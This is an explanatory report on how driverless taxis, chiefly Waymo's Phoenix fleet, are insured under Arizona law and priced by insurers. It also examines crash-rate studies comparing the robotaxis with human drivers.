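Waymo hasn't published its liability limits in Arizona. In 2017, a representative told Phoenix New Times only that the cars were insured and met Arizona's requirements for motor vehicles. California requires $5 million in insurance or bonds, so Waymo must carry at least that much there, and it would be surprising if a company of its size insured a car in Phoenix for only $25,000. But California doesn't publish the details either. When Waymo got permission to test 39 driverless cars there in 2018, regulators redacted the insurance section of its application because the company called it a trade secret. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit advocacy group, asked the state to release it.

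Waymo is more open about cover for riders. Its help pages describe medical payments insurance, bought from another company, that pays a rider's reasonable medical bills regardless of who caused the crash or what other insurance the rider has. Waymo says the insurance has no deductible and covers treatment within three years of the accident. It calls the cover "limited" and doesn't state the maximum. The insurance helps a rider hurt by a hit-and-run driver, but it doesn't replace lost wages or compensate for pain.

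Arizona also lets a company with more than ten vehicles registered in its name insure itself. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-4007. Self-insurers*, the company can apply to ADOT for a certificate of self-insurance. ADOT must first determine that the company can pay court judgments against it and will continue to be able to. Once certified, the company pays claims out of its own money. A company can also insure itself for part of the required amount and buy a policy for the rest, or use a captive insurer, which is an insurance company set up to cover its owner's risks.

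Waymo has more than enough cars to apply for a self-insurance certificate, but whether it holds one isn't public. Its help pages refer to insurance cards, which suggests it has a policy, but a company can have both a policy and a certificate. Large companies with a policy also commonly pay the first part of each claim themselves.

When a certified self-insurer also buys a policy, section 28-4009 allows that policy to have the lower limits of $15,000, $30,000 and $10,000, so an injured person depends more on the company's own finances. Uninsured-motorist cover is also less certain under self-insurance. *7.8 Self-Insurers*, a chapter of an older Arizona legal treatise, explains that a self-insurer isn't an insurance company and issues no policy, so an employer that insured itself didn't have to provide this cover to an employee under the general insurance statute. A robotaxi company would still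 have to meet the separate minimum in section 28-4038, if that section applies to it.

The certificate gives ADOT some control over how a company treats claims. ADOT can cancel it, after at least five days' notice and a hearing, if the company hasn't paid a final judgment within 30 days or has knowingly ignored a claim for 30 days. These grounds are much clearer than the "safe mechanical condition" test that ADOT must use to restrict a car. Losing the certificate wouldn't take the fleet off the road if the company could buy a policy instead.

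Tesla received a network company permit in Arizona in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The permit allows it to charge for rides but not to run cars without a driver. Tesla has said that owners will one day be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi network. Section 28-4038 lets a personal insurer refuse to cover a car while a "driver" is logged in to a ride app. If nobody counts as the driver, the insurer may not be able to rely on that exclusion, and a claim could fall to either the owner's policy or Tesla's.

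### How a claim proceeds

Section 28-4038 requires the driver to carry proof of insurance and show it after a crash. A Waymo has a QR code on each front door instead. Anyone involved in a crash can scan it, phone the company, fill in an online form or download the insurance cards. Waymo says that the car may drive on to a safer place before stopping, and that a signal on its roof dome shows it has detected the crash. The car also alerts Waymo's support staff. A member of the company's risk and insurance team reviews every collision.

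If a Waymo drifts into a Honda in Mesa and crushes its door, the Honda's driver can claim directly from Waymo or use her own collision coverage, if she has it. Her insurer is often quicker. It pays for the repair, minus her deductible, and then tries to recover the money from Waymo or Waymo's insurer, a process called subrogation. If it succeeds, she normally gets her deductible back.

An injury claim works differently because Arizona courts generally don't let an insurer take over a customer's right to sue for injuries. If the Honda's driver hurts her neck, she or her lawyer has to pursue Waymo for the injury, even if her insurer has already settled the damage to the car.

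When the two sides disagree about fault, Waymo has the better evidence. Section 28-4038 requires companies and insurers to cooperate in an investigation and to exchange the precise times when a driver logged on and off in the 24 hours before the crash. But this duty covers only the ride company and the insurers that provide its required cover, not the Honda's insurer, which may have to sue for the video if Waymo won't share it. The log-on times would also be little help with a driverless car, which might stay logged on all day. To identify the right tier, an insurer would need to know when the car accepted a booking and when the passenger got in.

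Waymo can also claim against a human driver who wrecks one of its taxis, which carry cameras, radars and lidars. Arizona's minimum property damage cover is $15,000, far less than the cost of replacing the taxi, and the driver is personally responsible for the rest. Waymo or its insurer can decide whether that is worth pursuing.

### Minimums in other states

Smith counted 38 states whose laws specifically address insurance for autonomous vehicles. Nineteen of them set the same minimums as for ordinary cars. No state requires more than $10 million. Some of the highest minimums, including $5 million in Connecticut, Maine and Vermont, apply to testing rather than to a public taxi service.

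| State | Minimum liability cover in Smith's survey |
|---|---|
| California | $5 million |
| Louisiana | $2 million for commercial vehicles without a conventional driver |
| Nevada | $1.5 million for robotaxi network companies; $5 million for testing |
| Florida | $1 million for cars operating in a robotaxi network |
| Arkansas | $750,000 |
| Georgia | $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per accident, $50,000 for property |
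| Texas | $30,000, $60,000 and $25,000 |
| Arizona | $25,000, $50,000 and $15,000 |

Arizona ranks last in this table, but the comparison is slightly misleading. If the app-based tiers apply, a Waymo passenger in Phoenix has the same $1 million minimum as one in Miami. Smith included Pennsylvania's separate ride-service rules but not Arizona's, and other states with low figures may also require more during a trip.

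The states' requirements differ more when the car is empty. California's $5 million would pay all four of the $400,000 claims in full. Florida's $1 million would pay for the pedestrian hit by a car awaiting a booking, because Florida's rule depends on whether the car is operating in a robotaxi network, not on what a driver is doing. Arizona's minimum would pay that pedestrian $25,000.

Pennsylvania requires at least $1 million in insurance for approved autonomous vehicles, and it requires ride services to carry $25,000 in medical benefits for pedestrians. Insurers normally pay these first-party benefits without waiting for anyone to prove who was at fault. Arizona has no similar requirement, and the medical cover that Waymo describes is only for its riders.

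## How do insurers price a car with no driver?

An insurer prices a driverless fleet from its claims per mile and the conditions it drives in. If the fleet's record is short, the insurer also uses those of other fleets or human drivers. Waymo has had far fewer liability claims per mile than human drivers, which should make its insurance cheaper. But the published record includes too few injuries to show what a very bad crash costs, and one software fault can affect every car at once. Waymo's premiums aren't public.

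### What the driver's record used to tell insurers

To set a car insurance premium, an insurer first multiplies how often claims happen by what the average claim costs. If 100 similar drivers cause four claims a year at an average of $10,000, each driver's share is $400. The insurer then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for bad years.

Insurers have traditionally judged risk by a driver's behavior, age, history and location (Sellers, 2025, *Will autonomous vehicles really slash insurance costs?*). They also rate the vehicle, because a heavy pickup does more damage than a small hatchback.

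A Waymo has no driver whose age or record an insurer could use to set a price. The vehicle and location still matter, and Waymo knows exactly how far and where its cars drive, which insurers of private cars usually have to estimate. Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won’t Drive Itself* argues that fleets also keep to limited areas where conditions are more predictable.

The insurer has to rate the software instead of a driver. A 45-year-old with a clean record will probably drive much the same way next year, but a Waymo may get an update next month that makes it drive better or worse. The miles it drove before the update then become weaker evidence of how it will drive. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road* includes whether cars are running current software among the new questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks.

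### One fault in every car

Ordinary car insurance works because crashes are mostly independent. One driver's mistake in Mesa doesn't make another driver in Glendale more likely to crash. An insurer with 4,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a claim in a year, can expect about 40 claims and will rarely see more than 60.

Now suppose that 4,000 driverless cars cause only 20 ordinary claims a year, but there is a one in 50 chance each year that a bad software update causes 1,000 more before the company stops the cars. The average is still 40 claims a year, or $400,000 at $10,000 each, but a year with the bad update would cost $10.2 million. The two fleets have the same expected cost, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve for the driverless one.

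Insuring more Waymos wouldn't spread this risk, because the new cars would run the same software. The potential loss is also growing. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

The company can limit the damage by stopping the fleet or sending out a fix. A fault that causes a crash every day would probably last a few days. A fault that appears only in an unusual situation, such as a particular layout of cones at night, could go unnoticed for months, but it would cause fewer crashes. A blackout or a dust storm can stop many cars at once even if the software has no fault.

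Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. But reinsurers are already wary of commercial vehicles. The Royal Gazette quotes an industry figure, Huebner, as saying that new deals to share commercial auto losses are "very, very difficult to get done". Many completed deals cap the reinsurer's losses, so the insurer would still bear any losses above the cap if a whole fleet failed.

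### Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles

The best public evidence on claim frequency is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of third-party liability claims (Waymo, *New Swiss Re study*, 2024). It covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from human drivers | 78 | 26 |
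| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction against newer cars only | 86% | 90% |

The human benchmark comes from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, adjusted by ZIP code to match where Waymo drives. If Waymo drove 60 percent of its miles in ZIP codes where people cause three claims per million miles, and 40 percent where they cause four, the benchmark would be 3.4 claims per million miles. This avoids comparing city driving with a national average that includes empty rural roads.

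The adjustment is imperfect because car insurers usually record where a customer lives, not where each mile is driven. A commuter from Gilbert who hits someone in downtown Phoenix can add to Gilbert's claim rate, so the benchmark may understate or overstate the risk on the streets Waymo uses.

The benchmark for newer cars covers models from 2018 to 2021 with features such as automatic emergency braking. The average car is much older than Waymo's Jaguars, so comparing the two would credit the software with some of the benefits of a modern car. The reductions barely change with this benchmark, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

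Liability claims suit this purpose because they are what a liability insurer pays. A Waymo that another driver rear-ends at a red light usually adds a crash to its record but no liability claim. The study still has several limits:

- **Authorship.** Waymo helped write the study and supplied its own claims. One of the authors, Tilia Gode, is Waymo's head of risk and insurance.
- **Open claims.** Both injury claims were still open, so their cost was unknown. People can also claim late, since Arizona generally allows two years to sue.
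- **Small numbers.** The usual 95 percent range for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7. At seven claims, the reduction in injury claims would be 73 percent instead of 92, which is still large.
- **Age.** Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, so the study covers less than a tenth of its record. It also ends before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public.

The lack of large losses matters most for pricing. Suppose the 26 expected injury claims cost $40,000 each, or about $1 million in all. One Waymo crash that led to a $5 million payment would cost more than all of them, even with 92 percent fewer claims. Waymo's claims probably cost less overall, but the difference can't be estimated from two open claims.

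Insurers disagree about whether this is enough. Chris Moore, president of Apollo ibott, a Lloyd's of London syndicate, called the study's 90 percent figure "a staggering benchmark". The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a US trade group, is more cautious. It wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers rate automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). It took this position even though IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* put Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix 76 percent below that of human drivers.

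### How much weight to give a short record

Actuaries have a standard way to use a record that is too short to trust by itself. They blend it with the average for a larger group, using a method called credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

Z is the weight on the fleet's own record, between 0 and 1. In the common Bühlmann-Straub version, Z = w / (w + K), where w is the number of miles driven and K is the ratio of the random variation in each record to the true variation between members of the group. K is large when records are noisy, which keeps the estimate close to the group's average, and small when members differ a lot, which gives each member's own record more weight.

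Suppose a new fleet has driven 10 million miles with one claim per million, the group average is three, and K is 30 million miles. Z, the weight given to the fleet's own record, is 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 claims per million miles. If the fleet has the same claim rate after a total of 90 million miles, Z rises to 0.75 and the estimate falls to 1.5.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, June 2026) applied this method to Waymo. It used crash reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, a federal order covering automated driving systems. Waymo had 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

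| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

The overall average is 5.59, so the estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.9 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city needs about that many miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate, and about 500 million before it counts for 90 percent.

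A rate of 4.37 may be too cautious for Phoenix, where it would have meant about 204 crashes over those miles instead of 134. Jang's more detailed model, which also accounts for road conditions and software versions, gives nearly full weight to the parts of the record with many crashes.

Phoenix's rate may look low partly because Jang overestimated the miles driven there. Waymo hadn't published monthly mileage by city, so Jang split the total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which gave Phoenix 40 percent. Phoenix is Waymo's oldest market, and its share of new miles is lower, at about a quarter in the first half of 2026, judging by the totals Waymo has published since. If Phoenix accounted for 30 percent of the miles Jang studied, its rate would be about 3.9. Jang probably underestimated the miles in Austin, a newer market.

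### Pricing a city before the first trip

Jang mainly aimed to price insurance for a fleet in a city where it has never driven. The model divides cities into cells about 460 meters across and describes each by its roads, intersections, population, land use and record of crashes by human drivers. It then scores how similar two cities are, with a maximum score of 1. The more a new city resembles an existing one, the more the new city's estimate relies on the existing city's record.

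Phoenix and Austin score 0.91, the highest of any pair, which seems right for two cities with wide roads and few pedestrians. But Phoenix has the lowest crash rate in the table and Austin has the highest. The mileage error may explain some of that gap, but the gap still suggests that cities with similar streets can have different claims.

For a hypothetical launch in Denver, which resembles both, the model's median forecast is 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent range from 0.2 to 3.9. Boston's forecast is 1.18, with a range from 0.14 to 8.3, and Miami's is 0.68, with a range from 0.05 to 11.3. An insurer could use Miami's range to justify very different prices.

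The medians also look too low, since even Phoenix, Waymo's best city, had a crash rate of 2.9. The likely reason is that the new-city forecasts seem to leave out the effect of one software version. About 99 percent of the crash reports carry that version's label, and the model estimated that it raised the crash rate about sixfold. An insurer that used the Denver median would be charging for a third of Phoenix's crash rate.

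Jang tested the method by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Letting crash rates differ by city worked far better than using one rate for all four. But using the similarity scores did no better than treating all the cities as equally similar. Jang's simulations suggest it would take about 12 cities to show whether the scores help. Waymo now operates in 15, though several are too new to have much of a record.

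None of these figures is a claim rate. Federal crash reports include crashes that weren't Waymo's fault, and Jang's rate is more than ten times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study. The model also covers only how often crashes happen, not what they cost. Insurers could apply the method to their own claims data, but they couldn't use these numbers to set premiums.

### From Phoenix streets to freeways

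The Phoenix record is most useful for pricing expansion within the Valley. When Waymo added Gilbert and more of Chandler in 2026, an insurer could reasonably use the existing rate because the streets, weather and software were much the same.

Freeway driving is harder to price. Waymo's early driverless cars in Phoenix kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). A car at 65 mph has about twice the kinetic energy of a car at 45. Freeways have no crosswalks or left turns across traffic, so they probably produce fewer claims per mile, but the claims cost more. Claims on surface streets are therefore a poor guide to how often freeway claims will occur and how much they will cost.

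Waymo's freeway record is also short and interrupted. If it had 5 million freeway miles, and K were 56 million as in Jang's city figures, Z, the weight given to Waymo's own record, would be about 0.08. The other 92 percent of the estimate would come from whatever group the insurer chose.

If human drivers cause two property claims per million freeway miles, the insurer could use two as the group rate. Or it could assume that Waymo's 88 percent reduction applies on freeways too and use 0.24. The first rate would make the price about eight times higher than the second, and Waymo's own freeway record would hardly affect the price. California's November freeway ban is a good reason not to assume the full reduction.

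Moving to another city raises a similar problem. Denver's streets resemble those of Phoenix, but driving in Phoenix provides no evidence of how the cars handle snow, and the weather measures in Jang's model are rain and fog. The Phoenix evidence applies best to ordinary driving in dry weather. An insurer would have to charge extra for other conditions until the fleet had driven in Denver for a winter or two.

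### What insurers sell in 2026

Arizona drivers can already buy insurance that costs less when software is driving, but it isn't for driverless cars. Lemonade, a digital insurer, cuts its per-mile rate by about 50 percent while a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on. It launched the product in Arizona in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026).

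Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state insurance legislators, cites Tesla's report of about 50 percent fewer crashes with the system on as the basis for the discount. This is weak evidence for a price, because Tesla sells the system and people may use it more on easy roads. A person must also supervise it, so the figure measures the system and the person together.

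Lemonade gets data from the cars. Its models use the software version and sensor precision, according to Reinsurance News, and the company says this lets it rely less on age, gender and location. A robotaxi insurer would need the same kind of data.

Waymo buys insurance for its cars as a group, as a taxi company does. Gode told MarketWatch that the policy covers the automated driving system while it is driving, because "Waymo is the driver" (Fortune, 2025). In Europe, Waymo has partnered with Allianz Partners for fleet, general and product liability insurance. The partnership starts in Germany, where Waymo plans to launch a commercial service in Munich at the end of 2027. The two companies will also study claims trends and risk models together (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*).

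Uber offers its driverless partners a single master policy, which Moore's firm, Apollo ibott, underwrites. It covers software developers, carmakers, fleet operators and owners at "preferred rates", according to Marsh (2026), the broker that helped set it up. Sharing one policy should reduce disputes among insurers over whether the software, the sensors or the maintenance caused a crash. The policy could reach Phoenix, where Uber planned to announce a new partner to succeed Waymo (Lung, 2026, *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix*).

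None of these companies has published what a robotaxi fleet pays. Goldman Sachs analysts put insurance costs at about 50 cents a mile in 2025 and expect 23 cents by 2040, according to Carrier Management (2025). At 50 cents, a fleet would pay $500,000 per million miles. Waymo averaged fewer than 0.5 liability claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study, so the fleet would be paying more than $1 million per claim. Some of that would cover damage to the taxis themselves, and insurers would want a large margin for rare disasters. Even so, a company with Waymo's claims record has strong reason to think 50 cents is too much.

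### When the fleet keeps its own risk

A large fleet operator that thinks insurance is overpriced can pay most claims itself and buy insurance only for very large losses. Waymo hasn't disclosed how much risk it keeps.

Keeping the smaller claims makes sense for a fleet that has few of them and can easily afford them. It leaves insurers with the risks that are hardest to price, such as a multimillion-dollar verdict or a software fault that causes hundreds of crashes. An insurer that covers only losses above $5 million per crash might go years without a claim, so it would learn little from its own experience and would have to rely on the fleet's data.

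The fleet operator also knows more about its risk than the insurer does. If Waymo's engineers thought a new software version was unusually safe, the company could keep more of the risk and buy less insurance. Insurers would then tend to get more business when operators were worried, and would have to raise their prices to compensate. Sharing detailed data would reduce the problem, but the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* describes concern that insurers have too little access to vehicle data to judge the risk.

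Insurers could lose a lot of business if large fleets replaced private cars. Personal auto policies account for about 37 percent of US property and casualty premiums, or 44 percent with commercial auto, according to *Fitch warns of structural shift as AV liability moves toward manufacturers* (Wells, 2026). Fitch, a credit rating agency, expects only a modest effect on auto insurers' finances over the next decade. In Phoenix, Waymo has at most a few thousand cars among millions of privately insured ones, whose drivers still buy policies priced largely on their own records.

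## Are the driverless taxis in Phoenix safer than human drivers?

Driverless taxis in Phoenix are almost certainly safer than human drivers on ordinary streets. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars there had 76 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. By Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, its rate of injury crashes in Phoenix is 71 percent below the human rate. The gap is so wide that even large errors in the method wouldn't close it. But neither set of figures covers freeways, and Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

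### Matching the miles, the roads and the crashes

A fleet that drives more will crash more, so researchers divide crashes by miles. Waymo's driverless cars had no police-reportable crashes in Phoenix in 2022, when they drove 0.45 million miles there, and 20 in 2024, when they drove 20.9 million. Human drivers, at their average rate in Phoenix, would have had about 97 such crashes over 20.9 million miles.

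Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi company counts every one of its cars that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles too. Police across the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo points out that comparing its crashed cars with the 5.9 million figure makes it look nearly 80 percent worse than it should.

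Crash rates also vary by city and street, so a fair benchmark comes from the same city and the same kinds of road.

Matching robotaxi and human crashes by severity is harder, because companies must tell the federal government about scrapes that most people would never report. Around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. Researchers can raise the human crash figure to account for this, as Waymo does for injury crashes, or leave out the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, as Teoh's team did.

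A crash rate counts every crash a car is in, whoever caused it. Waymo's rate therefore includes crashes that other drivers caused, but so does the human benchmark, so the comparison is still fair. Insurance claims are a closer measure of who caused a crash, and Waymo did even better on those.

### What companies must report to the federal government

The crash counts come from reports made under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, first issued in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), names 106 companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It took effect on June 16, 2025, and expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it.

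For driverless taxis, the order applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after it learns of the crash | Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployed, or a tow truck took a vehicle away |
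| The 15th of the next month | Any other crash with expected damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit something |

Disputing the blame doesn't excuse a company from reporting a crash. The order covers crashes that the car allegedly contributed to without touching anyone, and an allegation is enough to start the time limit for reporting. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

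The $1,000 reporting threshold took effect in June 2025. Waymo no longer has to report a crash in which, for example, another car hits a stationary Waymo and does $600 of damage, but it must still report the crash if the Waymo hits the other car. Crash counts from before and after the change therefore aren't directly comparable. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in the notes to its data. The change doesn't affect the study by Teoh and colleagues, whose data end in 2024.

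In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticized the new version of the program for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport. NHTSA counters that reports of fender benders seldom help it find defects.

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A company that files ten reports may have driven 100,000 miles or 10 million. Several organizations, including IIHS, asked for changes to the program in the spring of 2026, but NHTSA left the order unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency described the order as an early warning of defects that wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argued that collecting mileage would change its focus and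 increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outside researchers can calculate its crash rate, but they have to trust the company's mileage figures. A modest error would change the result only slightly: if Waymo had overstated its Phoenix miles by 10 percent, the reduction there would be 74 percent instead of 76.

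### How IIHS got from 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 cars. They removed duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes (such as a car running over small debris) or occurred while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable description, leaving 736.

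The three researchers read the companies' written accounts of those 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They always counted an airbag deployment, but usually didn't count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymos, 64 of them with no human driver.

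For human drivers, they took police records from Arizona, California and Texas, and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. They left out interstates and freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them in those years. The calculation is then short:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashed vehicles ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles
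- 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower

Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
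| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin's result means very little because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, its rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate instead of slightly higher.

The overall human crash rate is a slightly flawed comparison because people drove mostly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, while Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. If each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, or 67 percent fewer, so the flaw hardly affects the result.

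These rates are lower than the 2.9 federal crash reports per million miles in Jang's insurance model for Phoenix, because most federal reports describe crashes too minor for anyone to call the police.

### Rear-ended more often than rear-ending

Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the kind of crash. The rates below are per million miles across all four cities.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Could it be chance? |
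|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | No |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | Just possibly |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower | No |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower | No |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower | No |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 55% lower | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower | Yes |
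| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | Yes |

The first two rows cover rear-end crashes between two vehicles. For human drivers those rates have to be equal, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's cars were six times as likely to be in front as behind. A computer doesn't get distracted by a phone, so it should rarely run into the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

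Other drivers seem to hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit human drivers. This suggests that Waymos don't cause many rear-end crashes by braking too suddenly, which some people suspect they do. Smoother braking might still prevent some of those 13 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64. Police databases have no matching judgment for human drivers, so these numbers can't be used to compare fault. The researchers also relied on Waymo's accounts of the crashes.

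The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for judging whether the streets are safer with Waymo on them, but doing better than the benchmark doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

### How wrong could the Phoenix figure be?

The 76 percent reduction in Phoenix is based on 31 crashes. Because of chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 66 and 84 percent. The researchers' choices could also change the estimate, and the published counts can be used to test each choice roughly. The human rate is 4.63 in every row except the last.

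| What changes | Waymo crashes in Phoenix | Rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 1.10 | 76% |
| Drop the "maybe" crashes | About 17 | 0.59 | 87% |
| Put back the discarded quarter of incidents | About 41 | 1.46 | 69% |
| Assume the researchers missed half of the reportable crashes | 62 | 2.20 | 53% |
| Add every Phoenix crash they judged too minor | 122 | 4.33 | 7% |
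| Cut the human rate by a fifth | 31 | 1.10 | 70% |

The researchers were probably right to discard those incidents. Police data usually leave out parking-lot crashes too, and a crash with a person driving isn't evidence about the software. Adding the incidents back assumes that discarding them was a mistake and that they were as likely to be serious as the rest.

Including all the minor crashes deliberately biases the comparison against Waymo. Its total then covers every reported crash, even some that involved other companies or cars with safety drivers, while the total for human drivers covers only crashes reported to the police. Waymo still does slightly better than human drivers.

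The last row allows for Arizona's lower threshold for reporting crashes. During the study, drivers there had to report a crash that did $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Phoenix police records therefore probably include more small crashes. Nobody has published how many more, so the one-fifth figure is a guess.

The estimate of human mileage may also be unreliable. Federal estimates of driving on Phoenix's surface streets fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, but the number of crashed vehicles hardly changed. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the miles had stayed at the 2023 level, Waymo's reduction would be 75 percent.

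The result covers only streets other than freeways, though leaving freeways out doesn't bias it for those streets. In the study cities, 22 percent of human crashes happened on freeways. If Waymo drove the same mix of roads as people and were only as safe as them on freeways, its 76 percent reduction would shrink to about 59 percent. Waymo has now done some freeway driving, but too little to test this assumption.

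Empty cars affect the injury figures more than the crash figures. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. In Phoenix, Waymo had seven injury crashes, or 0.25 per million miles, against 1.33 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent. If crashes involving the empty cars had hurt people as often as crashes involving the occupied ones, Waymo would have had about ten injury crashes in Phoenix and the reduction would be 74 percent. Having no one in the car to injure is a real safety benefit, but it doesn't come from how well the software drives. The benefit would shrink if empty robotaxis added a lot of traffic.

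Only the test that counts every scrape comes close to erasing the advantage. Several errors in the same direction could bring the reduction down to perhaps half.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published two main comparisons with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. The 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Peer reviewers assess the company's method but don't verify its mileage count. Outsiders can check the crashes, because Waymo lists the federal report number of each one.

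Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its safety website. By June 2026 it had 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, more than three times as many as in the IIHS study.

| Outcome in Phoenix | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.08 | 0.92 | 92% |
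| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.10 | About 90% |

These rates mean the taxis had about 52 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 180, and about one serious crash where human drivers would have had nine or ten. The serious category counts the worst injury to anyone in the crash, so it includes the crash that killed the motorcyclist in Tempe in September 2025, which is probably the one serious crash.

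A Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars can't explain the 77 percent reduction in airbag crashes. That reduction is close to the reduction in injuries.

In its human benchmark, Waymo weights each part of a city by how much it drives there, because dense areas have more crashes. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Undoing that correction for Phoenix gives 1.95 × 0.68 = 1.33, the same human injury rate that Teoh's team found. The exact match is partly luck, since the two teams drew their boundaries differently, but it suggests that neither picked an unusual benchmark for Phoenix.

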